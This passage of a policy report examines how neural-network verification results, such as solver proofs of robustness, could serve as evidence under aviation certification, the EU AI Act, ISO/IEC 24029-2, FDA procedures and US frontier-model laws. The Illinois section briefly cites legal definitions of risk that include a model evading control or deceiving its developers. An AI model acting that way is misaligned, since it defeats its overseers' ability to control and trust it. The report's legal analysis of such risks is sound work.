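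| LM-13 | The trained network is robust in adverse conditions | "Promising", but apparently limited to local evaluations |
| IMP-06 | Installing the network on its final platform has not harmed its properties | Specific methods, such as formal methods, "expected to be necessary" |

LM-12 requires evidence for the whole range of operating conditions, but according to the remark under LM-13, current methods work only locally. ForMuLA had the same difficulty. For LM-13, EASA also suggests using optimisation tools to search for inputs that mislead the network, then retraining the network on them. A solver is most useful for this when it returns SAT, meaning it has found such an input. *NN Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024) points out that a failed search does not establish robustness.

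Objective IMP-06 has the strongest wording. Engineers usually convert a trained network before installing it, for instance to fixed-point arithmetic, and the rounding can break a proved property, as it did for the water-tank controller. An applicant could meet the objective by proving that the original and converted networks stay within a stated tolerance of each other, or by proving the properties again on the converted network.

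A neighbouring objective, IMP-07, requires the applicant to analyse differences between the training platform and the final one, such as different mathematical libraries, unless the applicant verifies all the properties on the final platform. EASA adds that graphics processors will need separate guidance, partly because the order in which they process operations can vary. Szász and colleagues used this kind of variation to defeat every solver they tested. An applicant who wants to rely on a solver would therefore do better with fixed-point arithmetic on simple hardware.

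The Concept Paper is not binding, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. Until formal rules exist, EASA can refer to it in the Certification Review Items for individual projects.

EASA is now preparing the formal rules. On 10 November 2025, it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to extend the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference base this work on Issue 02 and include acceptable means of compliance. If EASA carries the remarks about formal methods into those documents, applicants will have a firmer basis for submitting proofs.

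In June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026, *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*). The draft adds symbolic AI, advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In its paper for the September conference, EASA asks for evidence from verification, robustness testing and monitoring in service, but does not mention formal methods.

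### The joint standard and the FAA

Industry and authorities are also writing a standard together, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International, a US engineering association, and EUROCAE, a European standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation to the FAA, described draft 7. The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 but warned that the schedule could change. It was still working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot.

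The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It also excludes any function whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects, because it goes no higher than Level C for airborne software. The Boeing network appears to have learned by reinforcement learning, so it would be outside this scope. EUROCAE's WG-114 lists a study of reinforcement learning as a draft due in June 2027.

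The committee's slides do not mention formal methods. They describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance at set thresholds and accepting some error, which fits test scores and statistical estimates better than proofs. However, an earlier outline of the standard, which Cofer showed in 2023, required evidence of stability, robustness and the absence of unintended behaviour. A solver's results could still serve as such evidence.

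Unlike EASA, the FAA is concentrating first on the evidence needed for specific uses, with broader standards to follow, according to its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. The agency expects to learn from the applications that companies submit, so the first applicant to present solver results would probably negotiate how much they count as evidence in an issue paper. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on research from 2021 to 2024, still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently.

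Cofer suggested starting with Level D software, for which testing against the requirements could be enough, with some additional information about the network and its data. He also suggested starting with simple networks that have a few numerical inputs. He thought these might be approved even at Level A, provided the applicant could justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, other mathematical arguments or extremely dense test data. He did not expect complex networks, such as those that process camera images, to meet these objectives yet. The ACAS Xu networks fit the simple category well, since each has only five inputs with known ranges.

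### What becomes public

There is no public record of an applicant submitting formal verification results for a neural network in an approved or pending aircraft product. The closest examples are research projects with EASA. Besides ForMuLA, these include work with the Swiss company Daedalean on a visual landing system and with Boeing on automatic taxiing. The Concept Paper includes both as use cases.

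The public can read guidance and proposed rules, buy the standards, and normally see that an authority has approved an aircraft. But the applicant's plan, code, test results and proofs usually stay between the company and the authority, as do the details of a Certification Review Item or issue paper. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the public record whether an applicant has tried to use a solver and failed, or succeeded without announcing it.

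Research partnerships disclose more, but the partners choose what to release. EASA published a public version of the ForMuLA report. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) reports that the second Daedalean project produced a 113-page public extract. Collins's competition benchmark goes further, because anyone can download the networks and properties and run a solver on them.

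The public relies on the authority to judge the evidence for actual products, so the authority needs staff who understand what a solver has and has not proved. EASA advises other authorities to ask what expertise, documents and audit access they need, what they can review themselves and what may need independent assessment. An authority without specialists in neural network verification could give a proof certificate and an open checker to an outside laboratory, under the same confidentiality rules as the rest of the file.

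## Product safety law: technical files, conformity assessment and standards

Most products sold in the EU follow a more uniform procedure than aircraft do. The manufacturer compiles a file of evidence, called the technical documentation. The product then undergoes a conformity assessment, which shows that it meets the legal requirements before it is sold. Some manufacturers carry out this assessment themselves, while others must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task.

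The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies this procedure to AI systems it classes as high-risk. None of the articles discussed here mentions solvers or formal proof, but several create occasions when an outsider could ask for a solver's result. The rules cover systems of any size, including the small and medium networks that solvers can handle. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

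A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or biometric identification. It can also be a product covered by one of the existing product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, provided that the product needs a third-party assessment. Medical devices fall into this second group.

The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).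 The new dates still stood in early October 2026.

A product that reaches the market before the new duties start to apply to it can avoid them for years. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model, it can keep selling more without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. A company that retrains its network may therefore have to produce evidence, while a competitor with an older, unchanged network is exempt.

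The amendment also makes the rules for products less certain. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it may then limit the AI Act's requirements, including those on robustness. The amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. In December 2025, the Commission proposed the same change for medical devices, but the July amendment still lists them among the products fully subject to the high-risk rules.

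### What each article could bring out

| Provision | Could it bring out a solver's result? | Who would see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15: accuracy and robustness | Only indirectly, since the company chooses its evidence | Users, if the company reports it in the instructions |
| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | Yes, if the company used a solver to validate the system | The company, and any assessor or authority that examines the file |
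| Article 43 and Annex VI: self-assessment | No, because no outsider takes part | The company |
| Article 43 and Annex VII: notified body | Yes, the body may require further evidence or tests | The notified body |
| Articles 21 and 74: requests by authorities | Yes, on a reasoned request | The authority |
| Articles 49 and 71: public database | Only if the instructions for use contain it | Everyone |

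Article 78, on confidentiality, limits what assessors and authorities may pass on.

### Accuracy and robustness

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour. Where appropriate, the company must take measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) argues that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience to disruptions to performance.

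A local robustness proof is relevant to both requirements, since it holds whether a faulty sensor or an attacker changed the input. A test with random noise mainly addresses faults.

However, a company can comply without any proof. Article 15 sets no radius, error rate or pass mark, and it lets companies achieve robustness through backup systems or fail-safe plans. Its second paragraph requires the Commission only to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Where the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also applies, a company can meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through that law's procedure. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance checklist, includes a yes-or-no question about whether the company has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A company could answer "yes" on the basis of a solver's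 results or much weaker evidence.

Users should receive some of this information. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, and Article 13 requires them to state the level of robustness for which the company tested and validated the system. The instructions could, for example, describe the system as "provably stable under a 3% measurement error for 91% of sampled patients".

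### The technical file

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the technical file to demonstrate that the system complies and to give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess it. Under Annex IV, the file must include the metrics for robustness, an explanation of why the metrics suit the system, the main characteristics of the test data, and all test reports, dated and signed.

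A solver run that a company used to validate its network arguably counts as a test, so the word "all" should cover failed queries and timeouts as well as UNSAT results. A company that filed 100 successful proofs but left out 67 failures would then have an incomplete file. However, the Act does not define a test report, so a company could claim that its unsuccessful runs were only part of development.

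The company must keep the file for ten years after the product goes on sale. This is a reason to use proof certificates in an open format such as Alethe, because a research solver from 2026 may no longer run in 2036. The amendment lets smaller companies provide the information required by Annex IV on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. If the form turns out to have no room for a property file or a proof certificate, the assessor would have to ask for them separately.

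Many companies build products on networks they bought from others. Under Article 25, the supplier and the maker of the high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. A maker without the weights could use this agreement to obtain the supplier's solver results, or the right to run a solver itself.

### Who assesses the file

For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, Article 43 requires self-assessment under Annex VI, in which the company examines its own technical file and signs a declaration. No one outside the company sees a solver's result unless an authority asks for it.

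Biometric systems are the only systems in Annex III that may need a notified body. Their makers can assess them themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or official specifications. For products in Annex I, the assessment follows existing product law. Most diagnostic software, for example, needs a notified body under the EU's medical device rules.

Annex VII gives a notified body increasing access to the system:

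1. It examines the file and, where relevant, gets full access to the training and test data, if necessary through a remote connection.
2. It can require more evidence or more tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
3. It can get access to the trained model, including its "relevant parameters", but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

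The second step is the clearest basis for demanding a solver's result. A notified body could ask a company to run a named solver on inputs the body drew at random. However, checking a proof certificate requires the weights from the start, and under Annex VII the body gets access to them only as a last resort. A company that wanted its proofs checked could offer the weights, or let the body run a checker on its premises or in a secure enclave. If a company refused, the body could argue that no amount of testing can confirm an UNSAT result.

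In the 2024 text, these powers also apply to medical devices and other products in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council describe their change to that paragraph as a technical correction, so the powers presumably remain.

Notified bodies also need the expertise to judge such evidence. The amendment introduces a list of codes for products and AI technologies, so that each body assesses only the types of system it has been designated for. Bodies that already assess medical devices and similar products may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months, until late January 2028. This period ends about six months before the duties for these products begin, so these bodies will need a designation under the AI Act by then.

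### Authorities, confidentiality and the public database

National authorities can ask for evidence after a product goes on sale. Article 21 requires a company to answer a reasoned request with all the information needed to demonstrate conformity. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, full access to the documentation and data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient.

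Article 74 of the AI Act refers to source code but not to a neural network's weights, which mainly determine its behaviour. To get access to them, an authority could rely on the EU's general market surveillance law, which allows access to a product's embedded software where necessary. It would be simpler if Article 74 also named the weights, as Annex VII does.

A company that gives a notified body or authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. Companies therefore have a reason not to call a sampling result a proof, and not to submit only the successful queries.

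Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. An outsider therefore cannot expect to get a solver's log from the authority.

The public database gives less detail but reaches more people. Article 49 requires companies to register most Annex III systems, and Article 71 makes most entries public. An entry contains a short description, the declaration of conformity and, except in areas such as policing and migration, the instructions for use. A robustness figure in the instructions for a credit-scoring system would become public, but the technical file would not. Products that are high-risk only through Annex I, such as medical devices, do not need to be registered there.

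### How a standard could turn "robust" into a test

Suppose a company says that its diagnostic network is robust. An assessor can test the claim only after someone has specified which inputs may change, by how much, what the output must do and how often it must do so. EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards. These are European standards written at the Commission's request, and the EU publishes references to them in its Official Journal. A company that follows one benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities start by assuming that the product meets the requirements the standard covers.

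ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), numbered 24029-2, is an international standard devoted to formal methods for this purpose. It runs to 23 pages and describes three steps. The developer builds a mathematical model of the network, states a requirement mathematically and applies a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer, which correspond to UNSAT, SAT and "unknown". The standard covers four kinds of property:

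| Property | What the developer checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same over a stated domain of inputs | Measurement error does not change a diagnosis |
| Sensitivity | Whether the output varies by less than a threshold | A small change in weight does not greatly change a recommended dose |
| Relevance | Whether the inputs that matter most are the ones experts expect | A vehicle classifier relies on the wheels |
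| Reachability | Which states a system can get into when the network controls it | An aircraft never enters a set of collision states |

Relevance is the hardest property to judge, because experts can reasonably disagree about which inputs should matter. ISO/IEC suggest agreeing beforehand on a procedure, such as a vote, to settle such disagreements. Verifying reachability requires a model of the network's surroundings, as the water-tank proof did.

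The standard also groups the methods, using "solver" only for programs that search for an exact answer, such as SMT and mixed-integer solvers. A second group, abstract interpretation, encloses the possible values in simple shapes, as PyRAT does. Reachability analysis follows a controlled system through time. Model checking explores the states of a system, such as a simplified model of a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. The standard covers transformers, but ISO/IEC note that their attention layers are the most difficult part.

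Its guidance applies throughout the network's life. During design, developers check which features the network recognises and whether it separates the classes. During verification and validation, they cover parts of the input domain and measure the effect of disturbances. After deployment, they monitor robustness in the conditions of use and look for changes.

A stability criterion must state the input domain and the permitted outputs, and it must hold throughout the domain, not only for a set of examples. Under this requirement, which would be useful to an assessor, a company with 100 local proofs around test images could claim local robustness at those images, but not stability for all images its product might receive.

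The standard does not set numerical thresholds, so a company could follow it with a radius so small that the proof has no practical value, as in the earlier example of an image whose pixels could not change. It is also voluntary. ISO/IEC present formal methods as a complement to statistical testing, although they add that only formal analysis can prove robustness. A European standards committee collaborated on the text, but it is not thereby a harmonised standard under the AI Act. A company can list it among the other standards it has applied in the technical documentation required by Annex IV, but following it does not give the company a presumption of conformity.

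The European standards for the AI Act are late. In April 2026, *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues) reported that the first, prEN 18286 on quality management, was in public enquiry and not yet cited in the Official Journal. The European committee is drafting a separate standard on accuracy and robustness. In July, the European Parliament and Council still gave late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and their amendment instructs the Commission to request further standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together.

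No harmonised standard requires a formal proof of robustness, and neither does ISO/IEC 24029-2. Even without requiring proofs, the robustness standard being drafted could make a solver's result easy to compare with other evidence by requiring companies to state the input domain, the permitted outputs and every failed query.

### Proposals to link legal duties to evidence

*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, observes that formal methods can supply machine-checkable evidence for a precisely stated technical duty, but not for organisational duties such as human oversight. Article 15 sets a technical duty but does not state it precisely. Three proposals try to supply that precision, and none relies on solvers.

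Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, break the Act's duties down into eleven requirements and list ways to check each one. Every check is either a control, meaning a process or document, or a test, meaning an empirical evaluation. It applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. For Article 15 they list seven checks:

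- stress testing
- detecting changes in the incoming data
- deliberately causing faults
- backup components
- red teaming (simulated attacks)
- handing control to a human after a failure
- checking that the model's confidence matches its accuracy

Formal proof is not on the list and does not fit the two categories well. An UNSAT result is not a process control, because it is evidence about the model, and it is not an empirical test, because it does not come from observing the model's behaviour. Buscemi and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, but an assessor who used it as a checklist could check off every item without asking whether a counterexample exists.

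In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certification procedure. First, an authority publicly sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. Then a program estimates the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if an upper bound on this rate is below the acceptable probability.

The estimate comes from RoMA, a statistical method that needs no access to the weights. It adds random disturbances to an input and records the highest score the network gives any wrong label each time. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforms them if necessary, and uses the fitted distribution to calculate how often a wrong label would win. Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a wrong label wins when it reaches 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations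 above the average, so the probability that a wrong label wins is about one in a billion.

A few thousand samples can yield a tiny estimated failure probability only because the method assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the observed scores. A network could fit the curve well in the sample and still fail much more often than predicted. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within one percentage point of the exact answer on networks the size of those for ACAS Xu. This is good evidence for a robustness figure of 94%, but not for a claim of one failure in a billion.

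A second program, gRoMA, averages the results over many random inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of the average. To be 99% sure that the true average exceeds the observed one by less than t, it needs this many inputs:

```
n = ln(100) / (2 * t^2)

t = 0.01             n = about 23,000
t = 0.000000001      n = about 2,300,000,000,000,000,000
```

The first is practical, but the second would take about 73,000 years at a million inputs per second. Levy and Perl nevertheless use a limit of one in a billion per hour, borrowed from aviation, in their worked example of an automatic braking system. They describe the example as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it. The limit is also a rate per hour, while RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed input, so comparing the two would require a conversion.

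Random sampling differs from a proof most when attackers are involved. If one disturbance in a trillion causes a wrong label, sampling will almost certainly miss it, and even a perfectly estimated failure rate would be negligible. A sound solver would never return UNSAT for that input set. Levy and Perl state that RoMA measures a system's own failures, not its resistance to attack, so their certificate could support the part of Article 15 on errors but not that on adversarial examples.

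They prefer statistics partly because they consider formal methods intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. Results on the larger networks in the solver competition show that this is too pessimistic. Their point about access is stronger, because a notified body often will not have the weights. Their first stage would be useful with either method. An authority could set the range of disturbances and the required share of inputs. It could then accept a proof when a solver finishes, and an estimate, labelled as such, when it does not.

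Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose recording the evidence in an adapted version of OSCAL, a format the US government uses for cybersecurity evidence about cloud services. A compliance officer writes each requirement as a metric, a comparison and a threshold, and gives the reason for the threshold. Software evaluates the requirement while the company trains or validates the model. It saves the result with hashes of the data and weights, and can stop the process if a check fails.

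They tested this on a credit-scoring model and on a system that outlines organs in CT scans. In the credit example, one rule required the ratio of favourable outcomes between men and women to be at least 0.80. The results table gives 0.818, which passes, but a breakdown by group gives 0.787, which would fail. The two figures may come from different data or definitions. A machine-readable file needs to identify the data and definition behind each figure, or an auditor's software will report a pass without showing that it is in doubt. The first author founded the company that develops the software.

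The format has no fields for a solver, a property file or a proof certificate, but someone could add them. An authority could then easily find every "unknown" in thousands of results. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues place the CT example under an Annex III entry on eligibility for public benefits, whereas medical devices are normally high-risk through Annex I. The choice of annex changes who assesses the system and when the rules start to apply.

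### What the FDA asks for and publishes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices itself. Most AI devices go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Novel devices and those with the highest risk go through other procedures that require more evidence.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers describe the model, the training and test data, and the measured performance, with confidence intervals and results for relevant patient groups. It also listed cybersecurity threats specific to AI, including inputs designed to mislead a model. The FDA focused on test results and did not request formal proofs. A manufacturer may include a solver's result as supporting evidence, and FDA reviewers can ask for more information about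 it.

The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The plan must describe how the manufacturer will test each change, so it could include rerunning a solver on every retrained network and applying a fixed pass mark.

The FDA publishes more about medical devices than the AI Act requires. It keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices and normally posts a summary for each 510(k) clearance, which briefly discusses the tests behind the decision. The 2025 draft includes an example of a model card, a short standard description of a model, for these summaries. Trade secrets in the full submission stay confidential. Instead of providing a summary, a manufacturer may promise to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks, and may remove trade secrets first.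 Neither route would normally give the public the model's weights or a complete proof certificate.

### From solver output to an assessor's file

Suppose a company sells software that uses a neural network with 128 ReLUs to read six blood values and recommend whether to refer a patient to a specialist. Existing tools can write and check certificates for networks of this size. Suppose also that the laboratory's analyser can be wrong by up to 3%, and the company wants to show that such an error does not change the recommendation.

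The company first converts this to the network's scale. One blood value is 100 units, and the software subtracts 80 and divides by 40, so the network receives 0.5. With a 3% error, the value lies between 97 and 103, and the network's input between 0.425 and 0.575. If the company had applied the 3% to 0.5 instead, the solver would have checked only 0.485 to 0.515, a fifth of the required range.

The company then publishes the network's hash, and the notified body draws 1,000 patient records from a hospital that supplied no training data. For each record, the solver searches for an error of up to 3% that would change the recommendation or bring the two scores within 0.1 of each other. This margin allows for rounding. One entry in the log reads:

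```
network:       hash of version 3.2, 32-bit weights
record:        417
input set:     six values, each within 3% of the record
property:      "refer" leads "do not refer" by at least 0.1
result:        UNSAT
certificate:   accepted by independent checker, no holes
```

For the 1,000 records, the solver returns 912 UNSAT results, each proving that a recommendation is stable, along with 61 counterexamples and 27 timeouts. The company can report a proved share of 91.2% and, with 95% confidence, a share of at least 89% in the population sampled. Of the 912 stable recommendations, 870 match the specialist's diagnosis and 42 are wrong, so the file needs to give both the number proved stable and the number that are also correct.

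| Part of the technical file | What the company enters | What the assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Description and version | Hash, software version, scaling of the inputs | Compare the hash with the device |
| Choice of metric | The 3% range, the margin of 0.1 and the reasons for both | Check the analyser's specification |
| Test data and reports | How the body drew the records, and all 1,000 results | Replay the 61 counterexamples |
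| Limitations | The 88 records without a proof, and the 42 stable errors | Ask which kinds of patient they have in common |
| Standards applied | ISO/IEC 24029-2, marked as not harmonised | Confirm that the property and domain are complete |
| Supporting evidence | The certificates, or an offer of supervised access to them | Run a checker on a random selection |

A machine-readable version could begin with four of the fields that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues define, though the company would have to add the metric itself:

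```
metric_key:                proved_stable_share
operator:                  >=
threshold:                 0.85
threshold_justification:   clinical risk assessment, section 4
```

The notified body still has to decide whether 85% is enough. It might accept the figure if a wrong recommendation would only cause an unnecessary appointment. If a wrong recommendation could delay cancer treatment, the body might require the software to request a second blood test whenever a small error could change the recommendation. The proof shows how many patients this decision would affect.

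The hospital that buys the software would receive instructions with the accuracy and robustness figures. A member of the public in the EU would probably not see the 61 counterexamples, and the AI Act does not require an entry for this product in its database. However, the EU has separate rules for in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples such as blood. If the software falls into one of the two highest risk classes under those rules, the company must provide a public summary of the software's safety and performance, which might include the robustness figure. In the United States, the same product's 510(k) summary might mention the robustness analysis in a sentence or two.

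## Disclosure and audit laws for developers of the largest models

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend mainly on what a system is used for. A newer group of laws depends on how much computation went into training a model and, in the United States, on how much its developer earns. These laws require developers to publish information, report to authorities and, in Illinois, undergo yearly audits. None requires a formal proof, and nobody could yet prove a broad safety property for the language models they cover, but a few of their clauses could accommodate a solver's result.

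The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ training operations and the American ones at 10²⁶. The networks with the strongest formal evidence are far below both thresholds. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each example, or for each token in a language model. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, so it would need more than 10²¹ examples to reach the American threshold. The largest models on which Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER have 70 billion parameters and would need about 240 trillion tokens.

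| Law and starting date | Who has the fullest duties | Main public documents | What only an authority receives | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (August 2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Summary of the training content | Technical documentation, safety reports | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, report on each new model | Risk assessments, incident reports | None |
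| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in California | Safety framework | Incident reports | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (2027 and 2028) | As in California | Safety framework, report on each new model, redacted audit report | Summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports | Yearly from 2028 |

### The EU's duties and the code of practice

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's AI Office can request the documentation, but the public has no right to it. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must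 document adversarial testing. A solver could in principle be such a tool, but solvers cannot yet handle models of this size.

Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must send the AI Office a safety framework and a report justifying each model's release. They must publish summaries of these documents only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. With some exceptions, they must also let qualified outside evaluators test their models.

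The code's examples of safety measures include techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. This is closer to formal proof than anything in the American laws. The wording fits a guaranteed bound on a probability, such as the one BEAVER computes for a single prompt, better than it fits a test score. However, signatories may choose from the listed examples, so none of them has to attempt such a guarantee.

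Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access through a programming interface or other appropriate technical means, including source code. The article does not mention weights, so an expert who wanted to run a solver would have to argue that this access includes them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

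### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that the law requires certain developers to publish a safety framework and to post a report before releasing a new model. They must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents. The most extensive duties apply to "large frontier developers", those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to ZwillGen.

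Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

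A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, according to Davis Polk. The amended text published by the New York State Senate contains a section on rulemaking. If that authority is broad enough, the office might be able to specify what form a developer's evidence must take without a new statute.

Neither state requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. A developer therefore writes its own framework, applies it and reports on the result. If a company stated in its report that it had formally verified a component, neither law would automatically require an outside check of that claim.

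### The Illinois audit

Illinois adopted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, serious criminal conduct without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors and protect unreleased weights.

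Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so auditors may have little past conduct to examine in the first audits.

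The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and reports, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The audit does not assess the model's behaviour, so an auditor could correctly find that a company ran all the tests it had promised, even if those tests were weak.

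The law gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. It does not mention weights here, so an auditor would have a right to them only if the audit could not reasonably proceed without them. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor could still run a certificate checker if the developer allowed the software on its machines, much as in the supervised arrangements described earlier.

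Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy, and if they request the report, that version may be redacted too. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees all the evidence. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

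The public cannot use the Illinois Freedom of Information Act to get incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, or any audit papers that the state obtains. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A counterexample found in a laboratory would not normally count as an incident in Illinois, because the state's definition covers actual harm, theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways.

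Among US laws on frontier models, only the Illinois act requires a third-party audit. DLA Piper (2026) makes this claim about all US AI laws, but New York City has required independent bias audits of hiring software since 2023. DLA Piper also describes a discussion draft in Congress under which developers would hire federally licensed verification organisations, and a Virginia law, SB 384, that orders a study of the same idea. Illinois lets developers comply with a federal law instead of the state act only if the federal law requires a substantially equivalent audit.

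### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about auditors of AI systems. Both apply to systems of any size, so they could cover auditors who specialise in the small and medium networks that solvers can handle.

The text of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), directs California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. An organisation applying for designation must state the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. If it used solvers, it could list them in its application, with its rules for choosing properties and handling timeouts. Designated organisations must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of their standards and methods.

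*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as a framework for independent assessments of safety risks. Developers do not have to hire the organisations that carry out these assessments, and the legal benefit of doing so shrank as the bill progressed. An early draft would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit performed to an identified standard as relevant but not conclusive.

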